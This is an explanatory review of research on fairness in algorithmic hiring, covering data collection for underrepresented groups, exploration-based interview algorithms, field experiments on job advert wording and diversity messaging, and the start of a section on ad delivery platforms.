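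### How far is the employer responsible for the pool?

Even if a skewed pool matters, the employer may not be to blame for it. An employer decides whom to shortlist, but schools, other employers, platforms and job seekers strongly influence who applies. Holding an employer responsible for something it cannot change is unfair and will not improve the pool.

Judging employers by their applicant pools also has practical problems. Researchers disagree about what to compare a pool with. According to Parasurama and Ipeirotis's earlier draft, a study of the odd-jobs marketplace TaskRabbit used the marketplace's entire workforce as the standard, whereas LinkedIn did not use its own. An employer could also improve its figures by inviting applications from people it doesn't intend to hire, which would waste their time and expose them to another rejection. And if one employer attracts qualified women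 who would otherwise have applied to another, its pool improves while the other's gets worse.

These are good reasons not to grade employers on the size of the shortfall, but weaker reasons to ignore it, because employers control some of what happens before anyone applies, such as the wording of the advert and, in part, who sees it. Where recruiters invite people to apply, as at Jobindex, there is little difference between selecting applicants and supplying them. Acting early also avoids some of the unfairness of acting late. The 40% target took the man ranked sixth off the shortlist. A better application form takes nobody off by rule, although he may face more competition.

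It seems fairest to hold each party responsible for the steps it runs. In the earlier invented example, where 20 of the 120 applicants were women, the employer should be held responsible for the form that most women gave up on. It shares responsibility with the platform for the advert's reach, and is much less responsible for women's share of the qualified people nearby.

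## Does collecting more data on underrepresented groups help?

When few members of a group apply for jobs, hiring models have few records of that group to learn from. One response is targeted data collection, or gathering more records from underrepresented groups. This can make a model more accurate for those groups, but it doesn't bring new people into the applicant pool unless the model helps to find or invite candidates.

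### Why thin coverage raises a group's error

Suppose a vendor has records of 9,000 men and 1,000 women, and trains a model to predict who will do well in a job. Chance has more influence on what the model learns about the women. If 25 of them had a career break, and half of all women with a career break do well, the share who do well in the records will typically be off by about 10 percentage points. With 2,500 such women, it would be off by about 1. The imbalance can also make the model fit women worse than men. If a career break predicts poor performance for men but not for women, and the model gives breaks a single weight, that weight will mostly suit the men, who supply 90% of the records.

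Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, separated the error that more records can remove from the error that they can't. Imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh sample of people. Noise is the error that would remain even with the best possible predictions from the recorded features. Bias, in this statistical sense, is the extra error of the model's typical prediction compared with the best possible one. Variance is the extra error that arises because each sample produces a slightly different model. A group's squared error is the sum of the three, so the gap between two groups is the sum of three differences, as in these invented figures:

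| Part of the error | Men | Women | Difference | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.02 | Record more informative features |
| Bias | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | Use a more flexible model |
| Variance | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 | Collect more records |
| Total | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.07 | |

Unlimited records on both groups would remove the variance but leave a gap of 0.03. Targeted collection may also reduce the women's bias, because it changes the mix of records and therefore the model's compromise between the groups. The difference in noise will remain until someone records better features. Chen and colleagues proved that when noise differs between groups, no model using the same features can close the gap without adding avoidable error for at least one group.

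One analysis used US census data to predict which of 32,561 people earned more than $50,000 a year. The model missed 45% of the high-earning women and 39% of the high-earning men. Increasing the training data from 1,000 to 10,000 records cut this gap by 40%, but fitted curves suggested that about 4 percentage points would remain even with unlimited records. The model also wrongly classed 11% of lower-earning men as high earners, compared with 3% of lower-earning women. More records would hardly change that gap, which the curves suggested would level off at about 8 points.

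Better features, such as finer job categories, might help more than data on more people. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of the high-earning women but only 16% of the high-earning men, a much wider gap than in other occupations. Chen and colleagues think the recorded features may explain managers' pay better for men than for women.

Models don't always have high error for underrepresented groups. When Chen and colleagues predicted deaths among 25,879 intensive-care patients, their model had the lowest error for Hispanic patients, even though they were 3.4% of the sample and White patients were 71%.

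### Where the next 1,000 records do most good

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula for how a group's error falls as a dataset grows:

error(*g*) ≈ σ² / *n_g*^*p* + τ² / *n*^*q* + δ

Here *n_g* is the number of records from group *g* and *n* is the total number of records. The term σ² reflects how much the model depends on the group's own records, and τ² reflects how much it gains from records of any group. The exponents *p* and *q* set how quickly the gains come as records are added, and δ is a floor that remains however many records are collected. The values of σ², τ² and δ may differ between groups, but the exponents are the same for all.

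Take the vendor with 9,000 men and 1,000 women, and suppose that for both groups σ² and τ² are 1, both exponents are 0.5, and the floor is 10%. The vendor can afford 1,000 more records:

| Dataset | Men's error | Women's error | Gap | Overall error if 10% of future applicants are women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 12.1% | 14.2% | 2.1 points | 12.26% |
| With 1,000 more men | 12.0% | 14.1% | 2.2 points | 12.17% |
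| With 1,000 more women | 12.0% | 13.2% | 1.2 points | 12.13% |

Adding 1,000 women's records helps applicants as a whole more than adding 1,000 men's, even though nine-tenths of applicants are men. This is because it doubles the women's sample, while 1,000 more men would enlarge theirs by only a ninth. A second 1,000 women would lower the women's error by less than half as much as the first.

Rolf and colleagues showed that overall error is lowest when each group's share of the records is proportional to (γσ²)^(1/(*p* + 1)), where γ is its share of the population. If two groups differ only in size, the smaller one should supply more than its population share. In the example, women are 10% of the population and should supply about 19% of the records.

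Real data fit the formula less neatly. In census income data, Rolf and colleagues estimated an exponent of 0.018 for women's own records, so ten times as many women would shrink that term of the formula by only 4%. They warn that such estimates are unstable. In another test, they fitted the formula to a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews in two genres and used it to choose the mix for a larger sample. On average, this gave a lower error for the worse-served genre than equal or proportional mixes did, with no rise in overall error. But over ten repeats, the recommended share of one genre in a sample of 40,000 ranged from almost nothing to 82%.

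A cheaper alternative is to give a small group's existing records more weight in training. Rolf and colleagues found that this helped most when a group was nearly absent from the data, but that it helped less than starting with a good mix of groups. It made little difference on the census data.

### Drawing from the group with the highest error

Adaptive sampling avoids the need to forecast the best mix. Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020), in *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, describe it as a loop:

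1. Start with an initial model, and set aside a comparison set of labelled records for each group.
2. Measure the model's error for each group on its comparison set.
3. Draw a new labelled record from the group with the highest error.
4. Update the model with that record and go back to step 2.
5. When the budget runs out, average the models from all the rounds and use the result.

For models such as logistic regression, they proved that the error of the worst-served group approaches the lowest level that any model of that kind can achieve. After *T* draws, the remaining gap is proportional to 1/√*T*, plus an amount that depends on the size of the smallest comparison set. A group therefore needs a reasonable number of records before the method can tell how badly the model serves it. *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification* (2021) treats the same problem as allocating a fixed number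 of draws, choosing each one based on the results of earlier draws.

The loop can waste most of its budget on a group whose outcomes are hard to predict even with more data. In the vendor's example, if the lowest achievable error for women were 12% instead of 10%, their error would stay above the men's no matter how many records were added, and the algorithm would draw no more men. Abernethy and colleagues suggest limiting this by taking a fixed proportion of the draws from the whole population.

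Adaptive sampling also assumes that one can obtain another labelled record from a chosen group on request. That is easy with a stock of medical images. In hiring, the label is whether a person got a job or did well in it, so a new record requires at least an interview.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent work casts doubt on the assumption that a group benefits from having more of its own records. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave pretrained models further training on a fixed number of examples, varying one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They used coloured digits, chest X-rays, skin images and online comments. For old and young patients in the X-ray data, the share made no difference. But a model trained without skin images from one source was almost 10% less accurate on images from that source.

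Alloula and colleagues found that the distance between the model's internal representations of two groups helped predict which groups would gain from more data. How scarce the groups had been in the earlier training and how badly the model served them at the start did not. If a model already represents men's and women's CVs similarly, we would expect little gain from adding women's CVs. A vendor could check this before collecting any data.

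The source of the extra records matters too. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) trained models on 1,000 intensive-care patients from one hospital, then added 1,000 from another. For one of the hospitals studied, extra data from any source improved predictions for White and Black patients but worsened them for those classed as "Other". Across hospitals, neither raising a group's share of the records nor adding more of its members reliably improved accuracy for that group. Choosing hospitals with similar patients did not reliably help either.

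Tan and colleagues traced much of the problem to differences in how often the outcome occurred. A model did badly for a group when the model's average prediction for that group differed from the group's true rate. The best results came from adding data and then adjusting the model's probabilities to match observed rates (recalibration). An employer that borrows other firms' hiring records would face a similar problem, because firms hire different proportions of the people they interview.

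Other results are more encouraging. *Mind the Gaps* (2025), a study of models that predict people's movements, found that choosing samples based on each group's size and the model's accuracy for that group quickly produced fairer predictions without lowering overall performance. The study covered only one county and relied on estimates of which group each person belonged to. In *Exploring Entropy-based Active Learning for Fair Brain Segmentation* (2026), giving extra weight to the worse-served group narrowed the gap between groups on brain scans, though random sampling usually gave the best accuracy. Sampling equal numbers from each group is no substitute for these methods. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) shows that equal samples can still leave unequal errors when the groups' characteristics are distributed differently.

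None of the tests described so far used records of job applicants. The closest are the census income data, which date from 1994.

### Donated and synthetic CVs

Employers and vendors rarely share hiring data, so researchers have looked for other sources. Fabris and colleagues propose optional surveys of applicants and campaigns in which people donate their CVs. The FINDHR project has used both donated and synthetic CVs.

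Donated CVs can show whether software reads foreign degrees correctly or ranks two similar candidates differently. They are less useful for training a model to predict success, because they normally come without an employer's decision or a record of the person's performance. Someone would have to rate them, and the ratings could be biased. Because donors are volunteers, few of them will be people who distrust recruiters or have no up-to-date CV, and the software may serve these people worst.

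The burden of donating data falls on the group already at a disadvantage. If one person in fifty agrees, collecting 1,000 CVs from a minority means asking 50,000 of its members. A detailed work history can identify someone even without a name. Rolf and colleagues warn that targeted collection can expose people to surveillance or bypass their consent. Before asking for donations, a vendor should train its model on half of the group's existing records and compare the result with a model trained on all of them. If the model's error on the group barely changes, more records of the same kind probably won't justify the burden.

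Synthetic CVs spare people the burden of providing more data. *Addressing Bias in LLMs* (Peña, Fierrez and colleagues, 2025) uses 24,000 invented profiles covering ten occupations. The profiles combine biographies with seven features such as education, experience and languages. Each profile has one score from a formula with weights from human resources experts, and a second score that includes a gender penalty. Researchers can train a model on the penalised scores and check its output against the unpenalised ones. They can't do this with real records because nobody knows the correct scores.

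But the link between the CVs and the scores is also invented, so adding thousands of women to this dataset would give a model more examples of the experts' formula but no new information about women's careers. Language models can write CVs that look much more realistic, but these have the same limitation. The models may also fall back on stereotypes where they lack information about a small group.

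### An algorithm that interviews people to learn about them

Interviewing more people from a group with little data produces real records and gives those people a chance of a job. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) tested this idea in *Hiring as Exploration*, using a Fortune 500 company's records of 88,666 applications for jobs in business and data analytics from January 2016 to April 2019. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their CVs, and nine in ten interviews did not lead to a hire. Black and Hispanic people submitted 13% of the applications but made up less than 5% of hires.

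Li and colleagues compared two algorithms, both trained at first on the 2,617 applicants whom the firm interviewed in 2016 and 2017. The conventional one predicts each applicant's chance of being hired if interviewed, and picks the highest. The exploring one, known as an upper confidence bound algorithm, adds a bonus for unfamiliarity:

score = predicted chance + 1.96 × √((*x* − *x̄*)ᵀ *V*⁻¹ (*x* − *x̄*))

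Here *x* lists the applicant's characteristics, *x̄* is the average, and *V* measures how much the characteristics vary across the training records. The bonus is large for an applicant who differs from the average in ways the records seldom cover.

Suppose the bonus depends on a single yes-or-no trait, which 100 of 2,500 training records have. An applicant with the trait gets a bonus of about 0.19, and one without it gets about 0.01. After the firm interviews another 300 people with the trait, the bonus for applicants who have it falls to about 0.09. In the real data, the bonus depended on education, work history and location as well as on race and gender, so Black and Hispanic applicants had only slightly larger bonuses on average.

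Each algorithm then chose from the 39,947 applications of 2018 and early 2019, taking as many people as the recruiters had interviewed:

| Who chooses | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Women's share of interviewees | Share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Conventional algorithm | 4.2% | 41% | 32% (estimated) |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 38% | 27% (estimated) |

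Both algorithms seem to have been much better than the recruiters at finding people the firm would hire, but only the exploring algorithm also chose more Black and Hispanic applicants.

The hiring rates are estimates because the firm never interviewed most of the people the algorithms chose. Li and colleagues inferred the rates from similar applicants whom it did interview. This works only if recruiters did not spot good candidates from information missing from the data. Recruiters saw little beyond the application itself. The firm also assigned applicants to them at random, so Li and colleagues could compare strict recruiters with lenient ones, and the applicants chosen by strict recruiters did no better at interview. They also compared borderline applicants, who got an interview only because a lenient recruiter read their CV. Of those with high scores from the exploring algorithm, 8.5%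 were hired, against 6.3% of those with low scores, but the margins of error are wide enough for this difference to be chance.

Two variants help explain the result. When the exploring algorithm could not see race, ethnicity or gender, the Black and Hispanic share of interviewees fell to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure, while the Asian share rose from 43% to 63%. When Li and colleagues made the conventional algorithm match the racial mix of each batch of 100 applicants, its estimated hiring rate fell to about 10%. This is probably because a fixed quota forces the algorithm to pick weaker candidates from a group when a batch has few strong ones, and limits how many it can pick when a batch has many.

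The exploring algorithm would fail the usual impact-ratio check. Black and Hispanic applicants, treated as one group, submitted 13.3% of the applications in the test period. Compared with everyone else, their impact ratio is about 0.68 under the recruiters' choices and 0.29 under the conventional algorithm. Under the exploring algorithm, they get interviews at about twice the rate of everyone else, whose impact ratio is 0.48. An employer would need a legal justification for that difference, even though the algorithm has no diversity target.

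The purpose of exploring is to learn, but Li and colleagues saw no sign that either algorithm improved over the 16 months, so the rise in diversity seems to have come mainly from the bonus itself. In a simulation where Black applicants became steadily more likely to succeed, the exploring algorithm detected the change much sooner than the conventional one, which rarely chose Black applicants and so had little evidence about them.

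In this test, the exploring algorithm could learn only from the applicants it chose whom recruiters had also interviewed, whereas in real use it could learn from everyone it chose. It also did not affect who was interviewed. A firm could test whether the gains are real by randomly assigning vacancies to recruiters or algorithms.

### What more records cannot fix

Li and colleagues use the firm's hiring decisions as labels, and they interpret their results as showing whether algorithms can improve decisions by the firm's standards. If those standards are unfair, more records don't help. Suppose half of the women in a job do well, but biased managers record half of those successes as failures, so the recorded success rate is 25%. With 100 records, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 33%. With 10,000, it runs from about 24% to 26%, which is more precise but still far from the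 true rate of 50%.

Exploring does not correct biased labels. In simulations where a minority group's quality fell, the exploring algorithm selected far fewer people from that group. It would do the same if interviewers marked the group down unfairly, because the data would look the same. Job performance might be a better label, but Li and colleagues had ratings for only 180 of the people hired, and Fabris and colleagues cite evidence that stereotypes affect supervisors' ratings of women and Black employees. Chen and colleagues did not include biased labels in their analysis.

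Peña and colleagues removed gender information from the model and report that this stopped it from reproducing the built-in penalty. The method works only if the bias depends on gender or on traces of it that the method can find, and it removes information that might help a model interpret a career break correctly.

Better data would widen later applicant pools only if it improved the software that recommends vacancies or suggests candidates to recruiters, or if fairer treatment persuaded more people to apply again. None of the studies described here measured either effect.

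## What brings in more applicants from underrepresented groups?

Employers can also try to change the applicant pool directly by rewording adverts, trimming the requirements, adding a message about diversity, altering the application process or looking for candidates in new places. The best evidence comes from field experiments, in which researchers randomly vary what real job seekers see and compare who applies. Changes of tone have usually had little effect. The larger effects have come from telling people something they did not know about the job or the employer, but even these would rarely make up a big shortfall.

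### Gendered words

Gaucher, Friesen and Kay (2011), in *Evidence that gendered wording in job advertisements exists and sustains gender inequality*, found that women rated jobs as less appealing when the adverts used "masculine" words. This finding doesn't show whether such words reduce applications from women.

Castilla and Rho (2023), in *The Gendering of Job Postings in the Online Recruitment Process*, tested whether gendered wording in job postings affects who applies. According to ERE, a recruitment news site, they first analysed data on 487,000 job seekers and 296,000 US job postings. They gave each posting a femininity score, treating words such as "compassionate" and "helpful" as feminine and words such as "aggressive" and "decisive" as masculine. Women's responses barely varied with the score. In an experiment with 2,500 job seekers, they then randomly varied the wording of one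 advert (feminine, masculine or neutral) and the recruiter's gender (female, male or unstated). Neither had a statistically significant effect on whether women applied, according to Women in Academia Report's *Study Finds That Altering Gender-Based Language in Job Postings Does Little* (2023).

The experiment alone could have missed a modest effect. If half the participants were women, about 415 women saw each wording. If half of those women applied, the margin of error on a comparison between two wordings would be about 7 percentage points. A big effect is unlikely given the larger dataset, although employers who choose feminine words may differ in other ways from those who don't.

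*Gendered language in job ads and applicant behavior* (Chaturvedi, Mahajan and Siddique, 2025) studied 158,000 job adverts and 6.45 million applications in India. Jobs whose adverts stated or implied a preference for women attracted more women and paid less. But some of the gendered words were about flexibility and long hours, which are features of the job itself, so rewording the advert would not necessarily change who applies.

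About 8% of the Indian adverts openly stated a gender preference. *Spillovers and Scalability in Job Ad Experiments* (Del Carpio and Fujiwara, 2023) cites a study of a Chinese job board that banned such requests. After the ban, women's share of applicants for jobs that had asked for men rose by about 5 percentage points, from 5.6%.

### Job titles in gendered languages

In Spanish and German, most job titles have a masculine form that employers traditionally use for everyone. Del Carpio and Fujiwara tested gender-neutral wording on Get on Board, a Latin American job board for the technology sector. From April to November 2020, the platform randomly assigned all 2,535 submitted adverts to either its normal editing or gender-neutral editing, which changed *ingeniero* (engineer), for example, to *ingeniera/o*. The researchers analysed 2,201 adverts, which received 104,680 applications.

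On average, the new wording had no effect on women's share of applicants, and the margin of error rules out a rise of more than about 1.3 points. But the effect depended on the surrounding adverts. For each advert, Del Carpio and Fujiwara identified adverts for similar jobs posted within three days of it, which job seekers would probably have seen in the same search results. The platform had chosen which adverts to reword at random, so the share of these neighbours with neutral wording was also random. In the quarter of adverts with the smallest share of reworded neighbours (about 20% on average), neutral wording raised women's share of applicants by 3.7 points, from 14.6%. In the other three-quarters, it had no detectable effect.

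The likely explanation is that job seekers treat unusual wording as a sign of what the employer is like. In a second experiment, 546 women who had graduated from a coding course each rated two fictitious adverts. They thought firms with neutral wording were more likely to have an inclusive culture and to employ more women, but the wording did not change whether they felt they met the requirements. The effects were larger for the second advert, when the women had just seen the other style. If neutral wording works as a signal, it will stop working when every employer uses it, at least in the short run.

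This result is for a subgroup, so it deserves some caution. It is compatible with the zero average, since a rise of 3.7 points in a quarter of the adverts and none elsewhere would average 0.9 points, which is within the margin of error. The researchers also found that the effect did not depend on adverts posted one or two months later, which applicants could not have seen.

Gorny, Nieken and Trenkle (2026), in *The Gender of Opportunity*, ran a similar trial with 1,898 adverts on a German platform. They changed only the job title, for example from *Entwickler* (developer) to *Entwickler:in*. Overall, the change had no significant effect. In business and management, adverts drew about 2.4 more applications each from women, compared with an average of 4.9. The number of applications from men and the platform's score for application quality did not change.

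The 50% rise from three extra characters is an imprecise estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from almost nothing to about 4.7 extra applications. It was also the only significant effect among the three job categories, and women already hold 44% of German jobs in that category. In IT, where they hold 16%, there was no overall effect, although IT jobs at companies outside the IT industry gained about 1.9 applications from women, a result just short of the usual threshold for significance. Gorny and colleagues suggest that a friendly title can't overcome very pessimistic expectations. If they are right, the method will work least well where women are most underrepresented.

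Results are more encouraging when people make hypothetical choices. In *What Job Would You Apply To?*, 5,679 people in five Latin American countries compared pairs of adverts for the same job, and inclusive language raised women's stated interest without deterring men. Comparing adverts side by side makes differences in wording unusually easy to notice.

### Requirements

For *Gender differences in response to requirements in job adverts*, Nicks, Gesiarz and colleagues (2022) at the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research organisation, showed 10,468 people a made-up advert and asked how likely they were to apply and which requirements they met. Men applied when they met about 52% of the requirements and women when they met about 56%. The gap appeared only among less qualified people, because less qualified men were more confident that they met the requirements overall. It is much smaller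 than the gap in the popular claim that men apply when they meet 60% of the requirements but women only when they meet all of them. That claim comes from an internal Hewlett Packard report that contains no data to support it.

Cutting the list of qualifications in job adverts, which the popular claim implies would attract women, hardly changed the make-up of the applicant pool in an experiment on over 600 real corporate jobs at Uber. Abraham, Hallermeier and Stein (2024), in *Words matter*, randomly showed 60,000 people either the original advert or one without the optional and superfluous qualifications. Applications rose by 7%, with similar increases for men and women. The shorter adverts attracted less skilled women and put off some highly skilled ones, while the extra men had all levels of skill, including the highest. An employer that chose the best applicants might therefore have hired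 fewer women than before. Perhaps the longer lists had reassured highly skilled women that the employer wanted their skills.

Making requirements precise seems to work better than removing them. In *Whether to Apply*, Coffman, Collis and Kulkarni (2024) advertised work at two levels on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, with higher pay for the harder job. Only 6% of qualified women applied for the harder job, against 22% of qualified men, according to *Vague language in job ads push women away, new research shows*, an article in Women's Agenda. When the advert gave the exact test scores required, the share of qualified women applying rose to 29%, according to the same article. Del Carpio and Fujiwara, citing the same study, report a rise of 28 points, which would make it 34%. On either figure, the effect is among the largest in this literature, and the women it attracted were qualified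 by design. A follow-up with participants on the research platform Prolific gave similar results.

Exact thresholds are easy to state for standard test scores but harder for skills such as leadership. Nicks and colleagues tried replacing "good leadership skills" with a description that included managing at least two people, but participants found this no less ambiguous. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether clarity helps with such skills.

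### Messages about diversity and success

Many US job adverts state that the company is an equal opportunity employer, but this probably doesn't attract more minority applicants. Leibbrandt and List (2018), in *Do Equal Employment Opportunity Statements Backfire?*, reported that these statements put off racial minorities, especially educated job seekers and those in cities with white majorities. Their survey evidence suggested that minority job seekers feared being hired as tokens. The published version, *Do equal employment opportunity statements encourage racial minorities?* (2025), makes a weaker claim. It uses data on more than 2,000 job seekers in ten US cities, and concludes that the statements do not encourage minorities to apply and discourage them in some cities.

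More personal messages have done better. *Increasing Workplace Diversity* (Flory, Leibbrandt and colleagues, 2021) tested recruitment messages at a large US financial company that was recruiting first- and second-year students for a professional development programme. Students who clicked on the announcement saw a web page with either a neutral statement or one of several others, some of them about how much the company valued diversity. The diversity statements more than doubled racial minority students' interest and their chances of applying and being selected. The effects on women were generally not significant. The programme was not a job, but its participants were four times as likely as other applicants to become interns.

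*Signals from On High and the Power of Growth Mindset* (2021) reports a later experiment by the same team, which tested messages on about 5,000 people who had shown interest in the company's graduate jobs and internships. White candidates who saw the standard material were about 15% more likely to apply than minority candidates. A statement by the chief executive that diversity was central to the company's culture raised minority applications for the graduate jobs by 21% to 40%, enough to close the gap, but had no significant effect on applications for internships. Intern candidates responded instead to a message that they could develop the necessary skills at the company.

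The pattern could be real, since people with more experience may know better how much a chief executive's views matter. It could also be partly chance, because the experiment tested several messages on two populations and analyzed men and women separately. Presenting diversity as a competitive advantage had no clear effect on minorities or women, although one of the messages in the first experiment had also presented it that way.

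Role models can help too. Del Carpio and Guadalupe (2019), in *More Women in Tech?*, studied a five-month coding course for women on low incomes in Peru and Mexico. In Lima, they added a section to the recruitment message about a successful graduate, employers' demand for women and the network that students would join. The application rate rose from 7% to 15%. In Mexico City, they removed one element at a time and found that the role model mattered most, while the other two had about half as much effect. The extra applicants in Lima lowered the average test score, but the top group, from which the course would choose its students, was stronger. Only women could apply, so the experiment didn't test how men would respond to such a message.

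Showing people that others from their group do a job may not be enough to persuade them to apply. Delfino varied the recruitment messages in the UK's national programme for social workers, where men are underrepresented. Changing how many men seemed to work in the job had no effect on men's applications. Telling candidates that past workers had not been very effective attracted more and better male applicants, and the employer hired and kept more talented men. Delfino's survey suggests that this information changed how talented and less talented candidates compared their chances of doing well in the job.

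Even neutral information can slightly change who applies. Gee's *The More you Know* reports an experiment, covering two million people and 100,000 postings, that showed randomly chosen job seekers how many people had already started an application for a vacancy. Seeing the number raised the chance of starting or finishing an application by 2% to 5% and increased the number of women who applied.

### Hidden identities, AI assessment and forms

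If people stay away because they expect discrimination, hiding their identity should help. *Discrimination, Rejection, and Willingness to Apply* (Boring, Coffman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated labour market, where participants applied to recruiters for a coding task. When the CV hid gender and age, people who did not fit the stereotype of a coder applied more often. A real employer would have to convince applicants that their gender and age would stay hidden, since names, dates and career histories can reveal both.

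Surveys suggest that assessment by AI is more likely to put applicants off than to attract them by seeming less biased than recruiters. Research cited by He and colleagues finds that the public has a negative view of the fairness of hiring algorithms. Women are more negative than men, and video screening is less popular than CV screening. Job applicants also rate an algorithmic process as less fair even when the result favours them.

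Behaviour may not follow these attitudes. In field experiments on recruitment in the technology industry, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci found that women were more likely to complete an application if AI, rather than a person, would assess it, which narrowed the gender gap in completion. Their surveys suggest that women expected human evaluators to be biased. The experiments measured completion, so the result doesn't cover people who skip a vacancy because the advert mentions AI. It may also not extend to disabled people, who have particular reasons to distrust systems that score speech or eye contact.

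An employer that suspects its application form is putting people off can test this by randomly giving some applicants a simpler version. In the invented example used earlier, 108 women started the form and 20 finished. If half of them got the simpler form and 27 of those 54 finished, compared with 10 of the 54 who got the old one, the gap would be more than three standard deviations from zero, so one vacancy would be enough to detect it. Detecting smaller improvements, or improvements for smaller groups, would take more vacancies.

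Employers can also have language models write their adverts, as Fabris and colleagues note. Castilla and Rho's results suggest that a tool that only swaps masculine words for neutral ones will hardly change who applies. The Get on Board experiment also suggests that if many employers use the same few models, their adverts will come to sound alike, and job seekers will learn little about any one employer from a welcoming phrase. Models might be more useful for making vague requirements precise, provided that the employer, not the model, sets the thresholds.

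### Are the extra applicants hired?

*Distorted Signals and Evaluator Bias* (Fleischman and Saxena, 2025) studies a non-profit organisation in Malawi that was recruiting one field officer in each of 59 areas to work with farmers. The organisation advertised through village chiefs, public meetings and posters, and received 1,255 applications. In 29 randomly chosen areas, the posters showed that women already did the job and found it as manageable as men did. These areas received on average about one more application from women than the 7.1 received elsewhere, but the margin of error was nearly three either way. The women who applied there were as well qualified as those elsewhere, yet fewer of them got the job.

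The researchers traced this to the shortlist. The organisation invited five people from each area to an interview and tried to make half of them women. In areas with the most female-coded posters, women put more effort into parts of the form that say little about ability, such as listing a second reference. In a later test, 57 evaluators rated altered copies of real applications. They gave women credit for a second reference whether or not they could speak English, which the job required, but gave men credit only if they could. Less qualified women therefore reached the interview in place of better qualified ones, and did worse in it.

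This is plausible, but it rests on 59 hires, and only 14 areas had the female-coded version. It is stronger evidence that evaluators can fail to take advantage of a better applicant pool than that such posters generally harm women. Fleischman and Saxena also cite an experiment in India in which employers who advertised on an online portal received more applicants but changed whom they hired only if they also got help with screening.

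On Get on Board, among the adverts that stood out from their neighbours, neutral wording added 4.3 percentage points to women's share of the candidates whom employers did not immediately discard. The estimated effect on hires was also positive but very imprecise, because fewer than a quarter of the adverts had hiring data.

Employers could also lengthen the shortlist, so that a small group is less likely to be left off it by chance. If an employer rates men and women alike and shortlists 5 people from a pool of 100 men and 20 women, the list has about a 40% chance of including no women. With 10 people, the chance falls to about 15%. But a longer list doesn't add women to the pool, and it raises their chance of being hired only if the final decision-maker disagrees with whoever ranked the applicants, as in the simulations of balanced shortlists.

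### Small effects and large gaps

To compare these effects with a shortfall, the table applies the results of four experiments to the pool of 100 men and 20 women, with a benchmark of 40% women, on the assumption that the results carry over to this pool.

| Change | Rise in women's applications relative to men's | Women's share of the pool | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optional requirements removed (Abraham and colleagues) | About 0% | 17% | 0.42 |
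| Neutral wording where it is rare (Del Carpio and Fujiwara) | 31% | 21% | 0.52 |
| Gender-fair title in business jobs (Gorny and colleagues) | 50% | 23% | 0.58 |
| Role model and other encouragement (Del Carpio and Guadalupe) | 114% | 30% | 0.75 |
| Needed to meet the benchmark | 233% | 40% | 1 |

Even the strongest message leaves the pool well short. The middle two rows of the table are optimistic because they use the most favourable part of each trial, and the last experimental row assumes that men would ignore a message designed for women. Combining changes might do more, but the effects may not add up, because several of the changes seem to work by altering the same belief about the employer.

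The choice of benchmark also matters. Women hold only about 7% of technology jobs in Latin America, according to Del Carpio and Fujiwara, so their 14.6% share of applicants on Get on Board was already about twice their share of the workforce. An employer that used the workforce as its benchmark would see no need to attract more women. In the financial company's trial, the chief executive's statement closed the gap partly because the gap was small. That gap covered only people who had already shown interest in the jobs, and left out anyone who had never heard of the company or had ruled it out.

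### New applicants or someone else's?

Most of these experiments took place at a single employer, so they cannot show whether the extra applicants would otherwise have applied elsewhere. The Get on Board experiment gives some indication because it covered nearly the whole platform. If neutral wording had only diverted women from other adverts, unedited adverts should have received fewer applications from women when more of the neighbouring adverts were reworded. They did not, which suggests that the applications were new, although Del Carpio and Fujiwara acknowledge that their design was not ideal for this question.

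More applications from women do not necessarily mean more women in the occupation. Someone can apply to two employers but usually takes only one job, so an employer that hires more women may be hiring some who would otherwise have worked for another. Recruiting women into training, as the coding course did, seems more likely to increase the number in the occupation. Applying to another employer can still benefit the applicant, since a second offer gives her a choice.

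### Publication bias

Journals and researchers are more likely to publish striking results than null ones, so the published effects are probably too large on average. Two findings became weaker between draft and publication. The claim that equal opportunity statements backfire became a claim that they discourage applicants in some cities. *When to Apply?*, a 2021 draft by Coffman and colleagues, reported that clearer requirements narrowed the gender gap among qualified people. The published abstract reports more applications from qualified women and mixed effects for men.

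Researchers who register a study in advance can't quietly drop a disappointing outcome. The trials on Get on Board, on the German platform and in Malawi were all registered, and none found a significant average effect on the number or share of women who applied. Their positive findings come only from parts of the data. The financial company's second trial was also registered and found large effects, but only for some messages and some candidates. An employer should therefore expect smaller effects than the headline figures and test a change on its own vacancies before relying on it, which is easier with hundreds of vacancies a year than with five.

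## Can job adverts and job recommendations be made to reach people more evenly?

Better wording or clearer requirements can influence only the people who see an advert. When an employer advertises on a social network or search engine, the platform's software chooses most of the viewers. This process, known as advert delivery, can show an advert mainly to men or mainly to women even if the employer asked for both. Software that recommends vacancies to job seekers can have a similar effect.

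### How a platform chooses who sees an advert

1. The employer sets a budget, an audience (such as adults within 50 kilometres) and a goal, such as clicks or completed applications.
2. When someone in that audience opens the site, the platform predicts how likely they are to do what the employer wants.
3. The platform holds an instant auction among the adverts aimed at that person and shows the winner.

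Employers can discriminate at the first step. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes how the news organisation ProPublica found firms using Facebook's settings to show job adverts only to people under a certain age. After US civil rights groups sued, Facebook stopped advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit adverts by age, gender or postcode, first in the United States and later in Canada and the EU. The ban does not affect the other two steps, which can skew an audience without any action by the employer.

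Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that Facebook's owner, Meta, uses to rank adverts in the auction:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the person will take an action such as clicking. Meta's software estimates both this rate and the quality score, and usually sets the bid too.

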